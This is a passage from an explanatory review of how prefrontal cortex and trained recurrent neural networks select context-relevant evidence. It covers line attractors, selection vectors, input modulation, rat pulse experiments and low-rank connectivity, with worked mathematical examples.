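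Third, irrelevant evidence displaced the state about as much as relevant evidence did, and in the same directions. This finding contradicts early selection most directly. In monkey A, strong motion in the colour context moved the state further along the motion axis than motion of intermediate strength did in the motion context. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the intermediate motion had a large effect.

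Finally, context shifted whole trajectories along the context axis, so that activity in the motion and colour contexts occupied separate regions of state space. The choice, motion and colour axes still pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts.

A 2022 reanalysis of these recordings disputed the third finding, concluding that the irrelevant evidence is compressed. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), a joint note by members of both groups, traces the disagreement mainly to the orthogonalization step, which the reanalysis had omitted. Rightward motion always favoured the right-hand target, so without that step, activity related to the coming saccade adds to the apparent motion signal. It adds much less when colour decides the saccade than when motion does, so irrelevant motion looks compressed even if the input never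 changed. The reanalysis had also treated colour as red or green, whereas Mante and colleagues treated it as evidence for one target or the other, so the same colour could count differently depending on where the coloured targets were. The joint note concludes that the monkey data are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs.

### Three models that the recordings contradict

Early selection predicts that irrelevant motion should hardly displace the state. In its usual form, it also predicts straight trajectories, because it assumes that relevant evidence pushes the state directly along the choice axis. The recordings from monkey A fit neither prediction.

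Neither the motion axis nor the choice axis turned appreciably between contexts, which counts against two further models of how the prefrontal cortex could select evidence without early selection. In both models, the motion input points partly along the choice axis in the motion context but at right angles to it in the colour context, so motion moves the state towards a choice only when it is relevant. The motion axis turns between contexts in one model, and the choice axis turns in the other.

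All three models assume that an input affects the choice to the extent that it pushes the state along the choice axis. This assumption seems almost unavoidable if we picture the state staying wherever an input pushes it. Explaining the recordings required a mechanism in which the same push, relative to the same choice axis, has a lasting effect in one context but not in the other.

This conclusion rests on both monkeys for motion, but only on monkey A for colour. In monkey F, the units' coefficients for colour and choice had a correlation of 0.85, whereas in monkey A the correlation between any two variables was at most 0.26. Colour evidence in monkey F thus produced nearly the same activity pattern as a choice, as early selection predicts. But a weak colour signal also appeared along a separate axis in both contexts, which early selection doesn't predict. Mante and colleagues say they can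 neither accept nor reject early selection for colour in this animal.

### A network trained on the same task

To find a possible mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a rate network of the kind described in the first section. Every unit received a noisy motion input, a noisy colour input and two context inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0. They trained the network to output +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus, depending on the relevant evidence, and used no neural recordings in training. After training, the irrelevant input had no effect on the network's output.

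The network's trajectories had the same four properties as those in the cortex. The match is less impressive for the third property, because the network's design guaranteed that the sensory inputs would arrive at full strength in both contexts. The result still shows that a network can solve the task without first weakening those inputs.

The researchers could also use the network to check targeted dimensionality reduction, because they knew its true input directions. The regression recovered the motion input's direction accurately when motion was irrelevant. When motion was relevant, the estimated direction pointed largely along the choice axis, because the accumulated total then also depended on motion. Removing the part along the choice axis corrects for this.

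For the fixed-point analysis, the researchers set the sensory inputs to zero and kept the context inputs on. In each context, they found many fixed points approximately in a line along the choice axis. At each one, the Jacobian had one eigenvalue close to zero, and the corresponding eigenvector pointed towards the neighbouring fixed points. All the other eigenvalues had strongly negative real parts, so states away from the line quickly returned to it. Each line had an attractor at either end, one for each choice.

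The network had one approximate line attractor in the motion context and another in the colour context. The two lines were roughly parallel and separated along the context axis. Only one existed at a time, because changing the context input replaced one with the other. A line attractor explains how the network can hold a total of the evidence, but not why motion counted in one context and colour in the other, since the line pointed in nearly the same direction in both.

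### Which inputs leave a lasting trace

To examine this, the researchers started the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. Either pulse pushed the state both along the line and away from it, and a motion pulse pushed it about equally far along the line in both contexts. But as the state returned to the line, it moved further along if the pulse was relevant and reversed its earlier movement along the line if the pulse was irrelevant.

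The linear system around a fixed point, d(δx)/dt = A δx, explains why. The direction of the line attractor is a column vector ρ, scaled to length 1, which satisfies

A ρ = 0

so a displacement along ρ stays where it is. This makes ρ a right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. There is also a left eigenvector s with the same eigenvalue, which multiplies A from the other side:

sᵀA = 0

This is the selection vector, and we can scale it so that s · ρ = 1. Now consider how the dot product s · δx changes while the state relaxes:

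d(s · δx)/dt = sᵀA δx = 0

It doesn't change at all. The state can therefore move only at right angles to s. A brief pulse i puts the state at δx = i, where the dot product is s · i. All displacements in other directions eventually decay, so the state comes to rest at some point pρ on the line, where the dot product is s · pρ = p. Since the dot product has kept its value throughout,

p = s · i

The lasting movement along the line is the dot product of the pulse with the selection vector. Pagan, Tang and colleagues give a longer version of this derivation in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. The derivation draws on H. S. Seung's 1996 work on how the brain holds the eyes still.

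The same argument applies to evidence that keeps arriving. An input i(t) changes the dot product at the rate s · i(t), so the network selects and adds up evidence in a single process, accumulating only the part of the input that lies along the selection vector.

### The rule in two dimensions

Let the line attractor be the horizontal axis, ρ = (1, 0). A motion pulse moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and a colour pulse by (0.5, −0.5). Each pushes it 0.5 along the line, and neither pulse ever changes. In the motion context, let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), which means

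dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −y

The selection vector is (1, 1), since adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 0. Its dot product is 1 with the motion pulse and 0 with the colour pulse. Following the state confirms this. After a motion pulse, y drives x up from 0.5 to 1 as it decays from 0.5 to zero. After a colour pulse, y starts at −0.5 and drives x back from 0.5 to 0.

In the colour context, let A have the rows (0, −1) and (0, −1), so that dx/dt = −y instead. Now x − y stays constant, the selection vector is (1, −1), and the outcomes reverse:

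| | Motion pulse (0.5, 0.5) | Colour pulse (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the line just after the pulse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final position in the motion context | 1 | 0 |
| Final position in the colour context | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a trial contains four motion pulses, three for the right-hand target and one for the left, and four colour pulses, one for the right and three for the left. If each pulse for the right adds 1 to the state and each pulse for the left subtracts 1, the state ends at 2 in the motion context and at −2 in the colour context, so the same evidence leads to opposite choices.

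Steady inputs also reproduce the sideways displacement. If m and c are now the strengths of constant motion and colour inputs, the equations for the motion context become

dx/dt = y + ½(m + c)

dy/dt = −y + ½(m − c)

Soon y settles at ½(m − c), and x then grows at the rate m. In the colour context, y settles at the same value, but x grows at the rate c. The displacement from the line therefore depends on both inputs and is the same in both contexts, although only one input affects the total. An experimenter who measured y would find the irrelevant evidence fully represented, as Mante and colleagues did. The trained network has many more dimensions, so motion and colour can each have their own axis.

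### Why the push along the line is misleading

The selection vector can differ from the line attractor only because A is non-normal. In the motion context of the example, A's eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, −1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of at right angles. If A were symmetric, its left and right eigenvectors would be the same, and s would equal ρ. Each pulse would move the state along the line only by the pulse's component in that direction. Motion and colour would each count 0.5 in both contexts, and the network could select evidence only by changing the inputs or turning the line, as in the three models that the recordings contradict.

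Intuitions from symmetric systems are therefore a poor guide here. Pagan and colleagues point out that a trained network is very unlikely to be symmetric unless its designer forces it to be, and that brains aren't thought to have symmetric connections either. They also give three systems that receive the same input, (1, 0.8). The input is almost parallel to the line attractor in the first, roughly 45 degrees from it in the second, and almost at right angles to it in the third, but the lasting movement is 0.2 in all three.

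In the trained network, the selection vector hardly changed direction along each line of fixed points, so the rule derived for one fixed point was useful at the others. At every fixed point, the vector had a strong component along the relevant input and was approximately orthogonal to the irrelevant one. The linear systems also predicted the full network's responses to brief pulses well.

### How context changes the selection vector

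The connections stay the same when the context changes, but the Jacobian also depends on the slopes of the units' response curves. The context input moves the state to a region where some of these slopes are steeper and others flatter, which changes the Jacobian.

In the two-dimensional example, the effect of y on x had to change from +1 to −1. Changing the slopes can do this by shifting the balance between two groups of units, but not by reversing the sign of a single connection, because the slopes are never negative. Suppose y excites x through one group, with strength 2g₁, and inhibits it through another, with strength 2g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the groups' slopes. The net effect, 2(g₁ − g₂), is +1 if the slopes are 0.75 and 0.25, and −1 if the context input swaps them.

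This account depends partly on how one writes the equations. Mante and colleagues linearized the units' activations. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) point out in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after* that changes in the slopes cannot appear as changes in the input in this form.

### Where the network and the recordings differ

The displacement along the motion and colour axes faded in the cortex before the dots disappeared, but in the network it lasted as long as the input did. Mante and colleagues suggest that sensory input to the prefrontal cortex weakens once the monkey has reached a decision. Nothing in the network's training required a similar weakening, since its inputs stayed on and only its final output mattered.

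The cortical trajectories also differed between the two choices, and in both monkeys, especially F, the population tended to drift towards one choice regardless of the evidence. The researchers attribute this departure from a perfect line attractor to urgency, a signal that grows with time and forces a decision before the stimulus ends. A second possible departure is instability, in which the running total of evidence moves away from its starting point faster the further it has already gone.

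They therefore trained two more networks. One had to reproduce an accumulated total that included urgency. In each context, it had a single stable fixed point, and the state drifted towards this point along a curve of slow points. Marraffa and colleagues later described a similar arrangement. The other network learned the task with only strong evidence and no internal noise, so it had little need to add up evidence over a long period. It had a saddle between two attractors, with slow points only near the saddle.

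Neither network had a line attractor, but both selected evidence in the same way as the original. The derivation suggests why. If the eigenvalue is a small number λ instead of zero, then

d(s · δx)/dt = λ(s · δx) + s · i

so the total leaks away or grows by itself, but the input still enters it only through s · i. The selection vector is therefore the more robust part of the explanation, and doubts about whether the line attractor is exact don't count against it.

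A more serious limitation is the assumption that each variable has one axis. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) used a newer method in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* and found that context, decisions and both kinds of evidence are each encoded in several dimensions. The activity first accumulated evidence roughly linearly and then began to rotate, which is impossible along a single axis. Activity that encodes the task variables only weakly may matter too. The two-step relaxation in the example works because one dimension drives another, and *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* argues that dimensions these analyses usually discard can drive decisions in a similar way.

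The trained network shows that the mechanism is sufficient for the task. Mante and colleagues found no consistent change in sensory firing rates with context in their recordings from a motion-sensitive visual area in monkey A, and they cite two similar studies with the same result. This makes early selection less likely, but they accept that the brain may use several mechanisms. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted the prefrontal responses equally well with a model in which context subtly changes the inputs.

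## Do the recordings single out one mechanism for that decision?

The lasting effect of a pulse of evidence is the dot product s · i, where s is the selection vector and i is the input. In the network that Mante and colleagues trained, context seemed to change s but not i. But a change in either vector can change the dot product, and the monkey recordings show neither vector directly. Pagan and colleagues worked out the alternatives and then looked for them in rats.

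### Three ways to change the effect of a pulse

Let s₁ and i₁ be the two vectors when the evidence is relevant, and s₂ and i₂ the same vectors when it is irrelevant. The network has to make s₁ · i₁ larger than s₂ · i₂. Write s̄ and ī for the averages over the two contexts and Δs and Δi for the differences, so that s₁ = s̄ + ½Δs, s₂ = s̄ − ½Δs, and likewise for i. If we multiply out both products and subtract, the terms s̄ · ī and ¼Δs · Δi cancel, which leaves

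s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi

The term Δs · ī is selection-vector modulation, a change in the recurrent dynamics. The term s̄ · Δi is input modulation. Pagan and colleagues split it again, by dividing Δi into a part at right angles to the line attractor and a part parallel to it:

s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = Δs · ī + s̄ · Δi⊥ + s̄ · Δi∥

They call s̄ · Δi⊥ indirect input modulation and s̄ · Δi∥ direct input modulation. If the line attractor points the same way in both contexts, the percentages of these three components describe any network that solves the task. For example, an inhibitory circuit that other researchers have proposed uses only indirect input modulation.

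Three small networks show each component by itself. The line attractor lies along the horizontal axis. Where a table cell has two values, the value before the arrow applies when the evidence is relevant, and the value after it applies when the evidence is irrelevant.

| | Selection vector | Input | Position on the line just after the pulse | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | (1, 1) → (1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 |
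| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) → (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 0) → (0, 0) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The total effect of context is 1 in every network, but only direct input modulation produces a difference between contexts at the moment of the pulse. Selection-vector modulation and indirect input modulation take effect as the state relaxes back to the line. With the relaxation dynamics of the previous section's example, the difference they produce grows as 1 − e^(−t), so it is 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three. The position on the line follows the same course under both, so measuring it can reveal how much of the context effect is direct, but not which mechanism produces the rest.

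In this scheme, i₂ is zero when early selection completely blocks irrelevant evidence. This case is direct in the table, but it would be indirect if the relevant input were (0, 1). Pagan and colleagues also warn against judging an input's effect by its size. If the selection vector is (1, 1), the input (2, −2) is four times as long as (0.5, 0.5) but has no lasting effect.

### Why the averaged trajectories look alike

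In the monkeys, irrelevant evidence moved the population state about as far as relevant evidence did, and in nearly the same direction. This is compatible with a change in the input, although it seemed to rule one out. Adding a third unit to each of the small networks shows why. Every pulse raises this unit's activity by 3 in both contexts, and the activity then decays without affecting the line. In the two networks with input modulation, the input then has almost the same length in both contexts, and its direction differs by less than 20 degrees. An experimenter would find the irrelevant evidence strongly represented. But the small change in the input alters its overlap with the selection vector, so a pulse still counts fully in one context and not at all in the other.

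Pagan and colleagues confirmed this in larger networks. They linearized the firing rates r, which gives

dr/dt = −r + D J r + D B u

where time is in units of the network's time constant and D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the units' response curves. Context changes these slopes. Because D multiplies both the connections J and the external input B u, this form can show both kinds of modulation, whereas the form that Mante and colleagues used can show only selection-vector modulation.

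The researchers then trained 1,000 networks of 100 units, each starting from different random weights. Even in the new form, the networks clustered near pure selection-vector modulation. To obtain the other solutions, the researchers kept a trained network's recurrent connections and replaced its input weights. Each of the three components is a linear function of the input weights, so they could solve for weights that gave any mix of components while ensuring that irrelevant pulses had no lasting effect. The engineered networks performed the task, and targeted dimensionality reduction gave trajectories like the monkeys' whatever the mix.

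Training by gradient descent had therefore found only one part of that space. This weakens the case for the original mechanism, because that case rested partly on a trained network's resemblance to the cortex. Networks with quite different mechanisms resemble the cortex just as well, but training rarely produces them, so they are missing from a sample of trained networks.

### Rats that judge location or pitch

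The mechanisms differ in how a single pulse takes effect, so Pagan and colleagues designed a rat task that used pulses of sound. For 1.3 seconds, a rat heard about 40 brief tones per second, each high or low in pitch and played from the left or right speaker. In one context, the rat had to turn towards the side that played more tones. In the other, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The tones came at random times that the researchers knew exactly, so they could estimate the effect of an individual tone.

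The rat recordings cover 3,495 neurons from seven animals. Five rats provided 3,285 neurons from the frontal orienting fields, an area that may correspond to the monkeys' frontal eye field, and the other two provided 210 from the medial prefrontal cortex. One rat provided 2,047 neurons and another only 54. As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence clearly displaced the population state. The choice axes for the two contexts were only 1.6 degrees apart on average, which supports the assumption that the line points the same way in both.

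For each neuron, the researchers fitted the firing rate as a sum of responses to the individual pulses, plus terms for choice, context and time. They projected the population's pulse responses onto the choice axis and subtracted the response to irrelevant pulses from the response to relevant ones. A difference that stays flat points to direct input modulation, while one that rises gradually points to either of the other mechanisms. Using the engineered networks, whose mechanisms were known, they confirmed that the slope of this difference tracks the share contributed by direct input modulation.

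The slopes varied widely among the rats, although all the rats performed well. The slopes also varied within a single rat, and the slope for location didn't predict the slope for pitch. Averaging over animals would have hidden this variation and might have suggested a typical mechanism that few of the rats used.

The theory also predicts that rats whose neural responses separate slowly should distinguish less between relevant and irrelevant pulses towards the end of the sound. This follows if a rat's choice depends on the position of its neural activity on the line at time T, because a pulse at time t then has only T − t to take effect. In the small networks without direct input modulation, a pulse three time units before the choice has 95% of its full context effect, but a pulse 0.1 units before it has only about 10%. With direct input modulation, both pulses have their full effect.

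To test this, Pagan and colleagues estimated how strongly the evidence in each 50-millisecond interval influenced the rats' choices. The steeper the rise in the neural difference, the more the behavioural difference declined over the trial, with a correlation of −0.73 across 14 points, two for each rat. They used pulses from the first half of the sound for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so noise in the same pulses can't explain the link. Taken separately, location and pitch each gave a correlation of −0.71, but this evidence is weaker because each correlation used only seven points.

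The result supports the idea that choices depend on the position along this axis, and that individuals differ in how quickly context takes effect there. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation. Recurrent dynamics too fast for their measurements could also look like direct input modulation. They think this is unlikely in most of the rats, because the measured speeds varied smoothly from slow to fast.

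### Two linear models that fit the monkeys equally well

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues went back to the monkey recordings and fitted models to them directly, without training a network on the task. Their models have the form

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + d

Here y contains the firing rates of the recorded units, x is a hidden state with far fewer dimensions, and u contains the motion and colour inputs, which the fitting procedure also estimated. In one version, context could change the recurrent dynamics A but not the input directions and strengths in B, and in the other version the reverse was true.

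The two versions predicted responses equally well in task conditions left out of the fit. Allowing both A and B to change brought no improvement. A version in which context could change only the starting state did much worse, so explaining the recordings requires a change in either the dynamics or the inputs. The models captured about 27% of the variance, which is reasonable for unsmoothed responses from a population that included rarely firing neurons. A more flexible model that could capture nonlinear dynamics did hardly any better.

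The version with changing inputs needed only modest changes. On average, motion input was 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and colour input was 22% weaker. The input directions turned by about 33 degrees for motion and 25 degrees for colour. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that some effects of attention in sensory areas are of similar size. Mante and colleagues found no consistent effect of context in one motion-sensitive area, so the change would probably have to arise later in the pathway to the prefrontal cortex, or within the prefrontal cortex itself.

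The researchers also fitted both versions to a trained network whose external inputs were the same in both contexts. The version with changing inputs was wrong about this network but fitted it as well as the other version did. To do so, it needed an unusually large hidden state and extreme transient growth, which might have served as a warning. Neither version showed these signs when fitted to the monkey recordings.

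Two mechanisms can produce exactly the same activity. In the network with selection-vector modulation, for example, the dynamics are dx/dt = −y when the evidence is irrelevant. After a pulse, y decays as 0.5e^(−t), and x falls from 0.5 to 0. Suppose instead that context leaves the dynamics at dx/dt = y, but another brain area adds an input of −e^(−t) to x after each irrelevant pulse. The two terms again sum to −0.5e^(−t), so x and y have the same values as before at every moment.

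An input that can vary freely over time can imitate any change in the recurrent dynamics. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues limited that freedom by penalising strong inputs. They also found that models with constant inputs fitted almost as well, so the ambiguity in the monkey data doesn't depend on inputs that vary over time.

### More than one slow direction

Both versions of the linear model also differ from a simple line attractor, which has only one slow direction. The stimulus lasted 750 milliseconds, and 35–55% of the directions in the hidden state had decay times above 224 milliseconds, depending on the version and context, compared with 20–22% in the trained network. The relevant evidence first entered directions that rotated and decayed fairly quickly, then moved to more persistent ones that didn't rotate.

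Aoi, Mante and Pillow had found two phases in the same recordings, but with the rotation in the later one. Their analysis also explains why motion and colour signals seemed to fade while the dots were still visible. The signals fade along a single axis, but the information persists because the activity rotates into other dimensions. The choice became decodable with more than 95% accuracy 300–350 milliseconds after the dots appeared, about when the straight phase of the choice signal ended. They suggest that this change of phase may mark commitment to a decision. They think the mechanism that Mante and colleagues proposed fits the straight phase but can't by itself readily explain the rotation.

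Aoi and colleagues describe the path of the activity, whereas the linear models separate the contributions of inputs and recurrent dynamics to that path. This difference may explain part of the disagreement about timing. Either inputs or recurrent dynamics can produce a curved path. The rotation is also not universal, since colour signals in monkey F showed no obvious sign of it.

In the preprint *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making*, Cohen, Aoi and colleagues (2020) fitted a nonlinear network to the monkeys' choices and neural responses together, with one model unit for each recorded neuron. They found a grid of fixed points for the different stimulus conditions instead of a line attractor.

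A leaky accumulator could produce such a grid. In the previous section's example, steady motion of strength m and colour of strength c bring y to ½(m − c), while x grows at the rate m. If x also leaks at a small rate k, it settles at m/k. Each combination of m and c then has its own fixed point, and the fixed points for the experiment's 36 combinations form a grid. If the fitted network works like this, its grid is compatible with an approximate line attractor, because Mante and colleagues found their line with the sensory inputs switched off.

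### Experiments that would separate the candidates

The averaged trajectories rule out a complete block on irrelevant evidence, and responses to single pulses can measure how much of the context effect is direct. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) looked for a further sign in the activity that would separate selection-vector modulation from indirect input modulation. In their trained networks, a larger share of selection-vector modulation went with stronger additional patterns of activity, which rose and fell between the pulse and the choice (rank correlation 0.90 across 3,892 networks).

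However, this measure failed when Zhang and colleagues added activity unrelated to the computation. A real brain is likely to contain such activity. They also built two networks with different mechanisms but identical activity, which no measure that uses only activity could tell apart.

Pushing the state off its normal path could distinguish the mechanisms. In the two systems with identical paths, an experimenter could briefly raise y by 1 while the evidence is irrelevant. If context has changed the dynamics to dx/dt = −y, x ends up 1 lower than without the push. If the dynamics are still dx/dt = y and an outside input does the cancelling, x ends up 1 higher, because that input doesn't respond to the push.

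Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated such pushes in their fitted models, 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In models where context changed the recurrent dynamics, pushes in several directions grew before they decayed. In models where it changed the inputs, the pushes decayed without growing, and models with both kinds of change gave intermediate results. The difference was much clearer in the activity of the whole population than along the choice axis, so an experiment that measured only the developing choice could miss it. Briefly removing the motion or colour evidence from the stimulus would be easier in an experiment, but in the simulations it produced only subtle differences between the models.

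Recording many neurons at once might also help. The pooled monkey data don't contain the random fluctuations that the population shares on a single trial. Those fluctuations naturally push the population's activity slightly, and how they grow or decay in each context gives information about the recurrent dynamics. Simultaneous recordings from the areas that supply the evidence would also constrain the inputs. The rats' results suggest that researchers should make these measurements separately for each animal and each kind of evidence.

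## Can the dynamics be traced to the connections between neurons?

Two networks with identical activity can have different connections, so knowing the connections could settle some disputes that recordings leave open. Fixed-point analysis describes the flow field but doesn't identify which connections produce it, and a network of 1,000 units has a million connections. Langdon and Engel (2025) point out in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* that a description of the flow predicts what follows a push to the state or a change in the input, but predicting the effect of a change in the connections, such as weaker inhibition, also requires knowing how the flow depends on them.

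### A thousand units and one variable

The dependence is easiest to see in a low-rank network, whose connection matrix is a sum of a few outer products. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, developed a theory of such networks. The simplest has rank one:

J = m nᵀ / N

Here m and n are lists of N numbers, and the connection from unit j to unit i has strength mᵢnⱼ/N. Without external input, the rate network becomes

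dx/dt = −x + m · (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ h(xⱼ)

The sum is a single number, so the units can drive one another only along the direction m. Any part of the state that points elsewhere decays as e^(−t), and soon x = k m for some number k. Substituting this into the equation leaves

dk/dt = −k + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ h(k mⱼ)

This is one equation in one variable, however many units the network has. Suppose that every entry of m is 1, every entry of n is c, and h is the hyperbolic tangent. Then

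dk/dt = −k + c tanh(k)

Fixed points are the values where k = c tanh(k). If c is between 0 and 1, the only one is k = 0, which is an attractor. If c = 2, there are two more, near 1.92 and −1.92. The slope of the right-hand side is then 1 at k = 0, so small displacements from it grow. The slope is about −0.83 at the other two, so they are attractors. In the full state space, the origin is a saddle with one unstable direction along m and N − 1 stable ones. With c = 2, the network is another one-bit memory, and here we can trace the memory to a property of the connections, the value of c.

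That property is the overlap between m and n, (m · n)/N, which equals c in the example. With the hyperbolic tangent, the slope at k = 0 is always the overlap minus 1, so the origin becomes unstable when the overlap exceeds 1. Strong connections alone don't make it unstable. If half the entries of n are 2 and the other half are −2, each connection is as strong as it was with c = 2, but the terms of the sum cancel, so dk/dt = −k and the network stores no memory. If the overlap is slightly below 1, a small k decays slowly. At 0.99, it takes about 69 units of time to halve.

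Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also added random connections to the structured ones. The random connections make activity vary more across units and weaken the structured pattern. If they are strong enough, they make the activity chaotic. When the random and structured connections have comparable strength, the network can still have two opposite states, but each unit's activity fluctuates irregularly around its average. *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure* (Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic, 2023) extended the theory to model neurons that communicate by spikes.

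### Designing connections for a task

The list n determines which inputs affect k, and the list m determines the pattern of activity that k produces. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to design, without training, a network that responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B. They set n equal to the input pattern for A and m equal to the output weights. Stimulus A then produces activity along m, which the output weights convert into a response. Stimulus B activates the units just as strongly, but its pattern is unrelated to n, so the output stays near zero.

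A response that depends on a threshold needs an overlap above 1. In the example with c = 2, let every unit receive a constant input u, so that dk/dt = −k + 2 tanh(k) + u, where k is now each unit's total activation. If the network starts at the lower attractor, it stays in a low state as long as u is below about 0.53. Above this value, the low state vanishes and k rises to the upper attractor. A second input can shift the threshold, so if a context signal contributes −0.5, the stimulus has to exceed about 1.03.

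Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used such shifts to build a rank-two network for a version of the monkeys' motion-and-colour task, in which the network had to respond only if the relevant evidence was strong enough. Each of its two outer products handles one kind of evidence, and the context signal raises the threshold for the irrelevant kind. Because the two halves of the design are symmetric, the network nearly has a ring of fixed points. The network can average noisy evidence along the slow path that remains, using a different side of the ring in each context. The 2013 study found two separate lines, but Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic cite later work by Mante in which the details of training determined whether a network had two lines or a ring.

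According to *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020), a rank-R network (one whose connectivity matrix is a sum of R outer products) has R collective variables when it receives no external input, and it can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system if its units form enough distinct populations.

The theory also predicts that if recurrent connections produce the main patterns of activity in real neurons, two neurons that both contribute strongly to those patterns should have stronger connections with each other than average. If outside input produces the patterns, there should be no such relation. Researchers could test this by imaging neurons during a task and then measuring the connections among some of them. However, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic warn that very weak structure is enough for these computations, so the relation could be hard to detect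 among random connections.

### When a network needs distinct groups of neurons

The requirement for "enough populations" raises the question of whether neurons in a computing network must fall into groups or can form a random mixture. Rank-one networks that select evidence by context show why groups can matter. Near a given state, the effect of an input pattern I on k is

(1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ gⱼ Iⱼ

where gⱼ is the slope of unit j's response curve. Context can change the slopes but not n or I. Suppose the units form two equal groups. For motion the product nⱼIⱼ is 2 in group 1 and 0 in group 2, and for colour it is the reverse. If the motion context sets the slopes to 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2, motion has an effect of 0.9 and colour an effect of 0.1. The colour context swaps the slopes and therefore the effects.

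If the same products are scattered over the units without regard to their slopes, motion and colour each have an effect of 0.5 in both contexts, because the average slope is 0.5 in both. Context could still raise or lower the average slope, but this would strengthen or weaken both kinds of evidence together.

Neuroscientists have tested this reasoning on trained low-rank networks. They treated each unit as a point in a "connectivity space", with its entries in m, n and the input patterns as coordinates. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the points, drew new units from it, and checked whether the resulting network still performed the task. A single Gaussian was enough for judging one stream of evidence, comparing the size of two successive stimuli, and combining evidence from two senses. It was not enough for making context-dependent decisions or judging whether two successive stimuli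 belonged to the same category. Networks drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians could perform both of these tasks.

*Linking task structure*, a commentary on this work, describes how the context signal acts on the couplings between the inputs and the network's internal variable, as in the example with two groups. Raising the rank did not remove the need for groups in the context task. The task does not fix the number of groups, since a network trained with different settings used three and had a fourth that took no part. The groups also need not look like separate types of neuron in a recording, because two Gaussian clouds can have the same centre and differ only in shape. The result is therefore compatible with the continuous mixture of responses that Mante and colleagues found.

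*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023) tests a prediction from low-rank networks against brain recordings. Networks trained on a context-dependent task predicted that the auditory cortex would contain two populations of neurons whose activity depends on context, each passing on its preferred stimulus in only one context. Recordings there confirmed this. The medial prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant stimulus, so selection seems to occur early in this task. A two-area model showed that signals from the prefrontal cortex could control this selection without any change in the connections between the areas.

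### The connections behind each way of selecting evidence

The previous section distinguished selection-vector modulation, a change in the recurrent dynamics, from input modulation, a change in the effective input. Zhang and colleagues showed that the two mechanisms require different connections, and that a rank-one network can use only input modulation.

The reason takes one line of algebra. In terms of firing rates r, the linearized network is dr/dt = −r + D J r + D i, where D contains the slopes and i is the external input. If we put J = m nᵀ/N and take the dot product of both sides with n, we get

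d(n · r)/dt = (nᵀD m/N − 1)(n · r) + n · (D i)

The quantity n · r therefore changes independently of everything else in the state, which makes n a left eigenvector whatever the slopes are. If the network has a line attractor, n gives the direction of the selection vector in every context. The selection vector's length also stays the same if the line keeps its direction. Context can then act only through the effective input, D i. Zhang and colleagues trained many rank-one networks and found that the selection vector stayed the same while the effective input changed. Irrelevant evidence was still clearly visible in the networks' average trajectories.

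To obtain pure selection-vector modulation, they designed a rank-three network. One outer product accumulates the decision, and the other two each create an intermediate variable for one kind of evidence. Let a be the strength of the coupling from the input to its intermediate variable, b the strength from there to the decision, and d the strength of any direct route. The total effect of the input on the decision is

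d + a b

In the designed network d is zero, a is the same in both contexts, and context changes only b. If a = 1 and b falls from 1 to 0, irrelevant evidence reaches the intermediate variable at full strength but goes no further. For a network with all these routes, the difference between contexts is

Δd + Δa · b̄ + ā · Δb

where bars denote averages over the two contexts. The terms with Δd and Δa are input modulation, and the term with Δb is selection-vector modulation. Zhang and colleagues proved that this division agrees with the one based on the selection vector. The advantage is that each term now belongs to an identifiable set of connections.

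If a network has many intermediate variables, most of its couplings do not start at the input, and any of these can support selection-vector modulation. Networks with higher-dimensional connections should therefore rely more on this modulation. Zhang and colleagues measured the dimension by dividing the sum of the connection matrix's squared singular values by the largest square, so singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 1.5. Across 3,892 networks trained without restrictions on rank, the rank correlation between this measure and the share of selection-vector modulation was 0.92. This may help explain why the unrestricted networks of Pagan and colleagues clustered near pure selection-vector modulation.

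### Why activity alone does not reveal the connections

Nobody has a complete connection matrix for the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, so researchers have to infer connections from activity. A two-unit example shows why this is difficult. Let m = (1, 1) in two networks. In the first, n = (2, 2), so all four entries of J are 1. In the second, n = (3, 1), so connections from the first unit are 1.5 and connections from the second are 0.5. Whenever the two units are equally active, both networks obey dk/dt = −k + 2 tanh(k), so they have the same fixed points and the same trajectories between those points. An experimenter could distinguish the networks by briefly exciting one unit, because in the second network the first unit has three times as much influence as the second.

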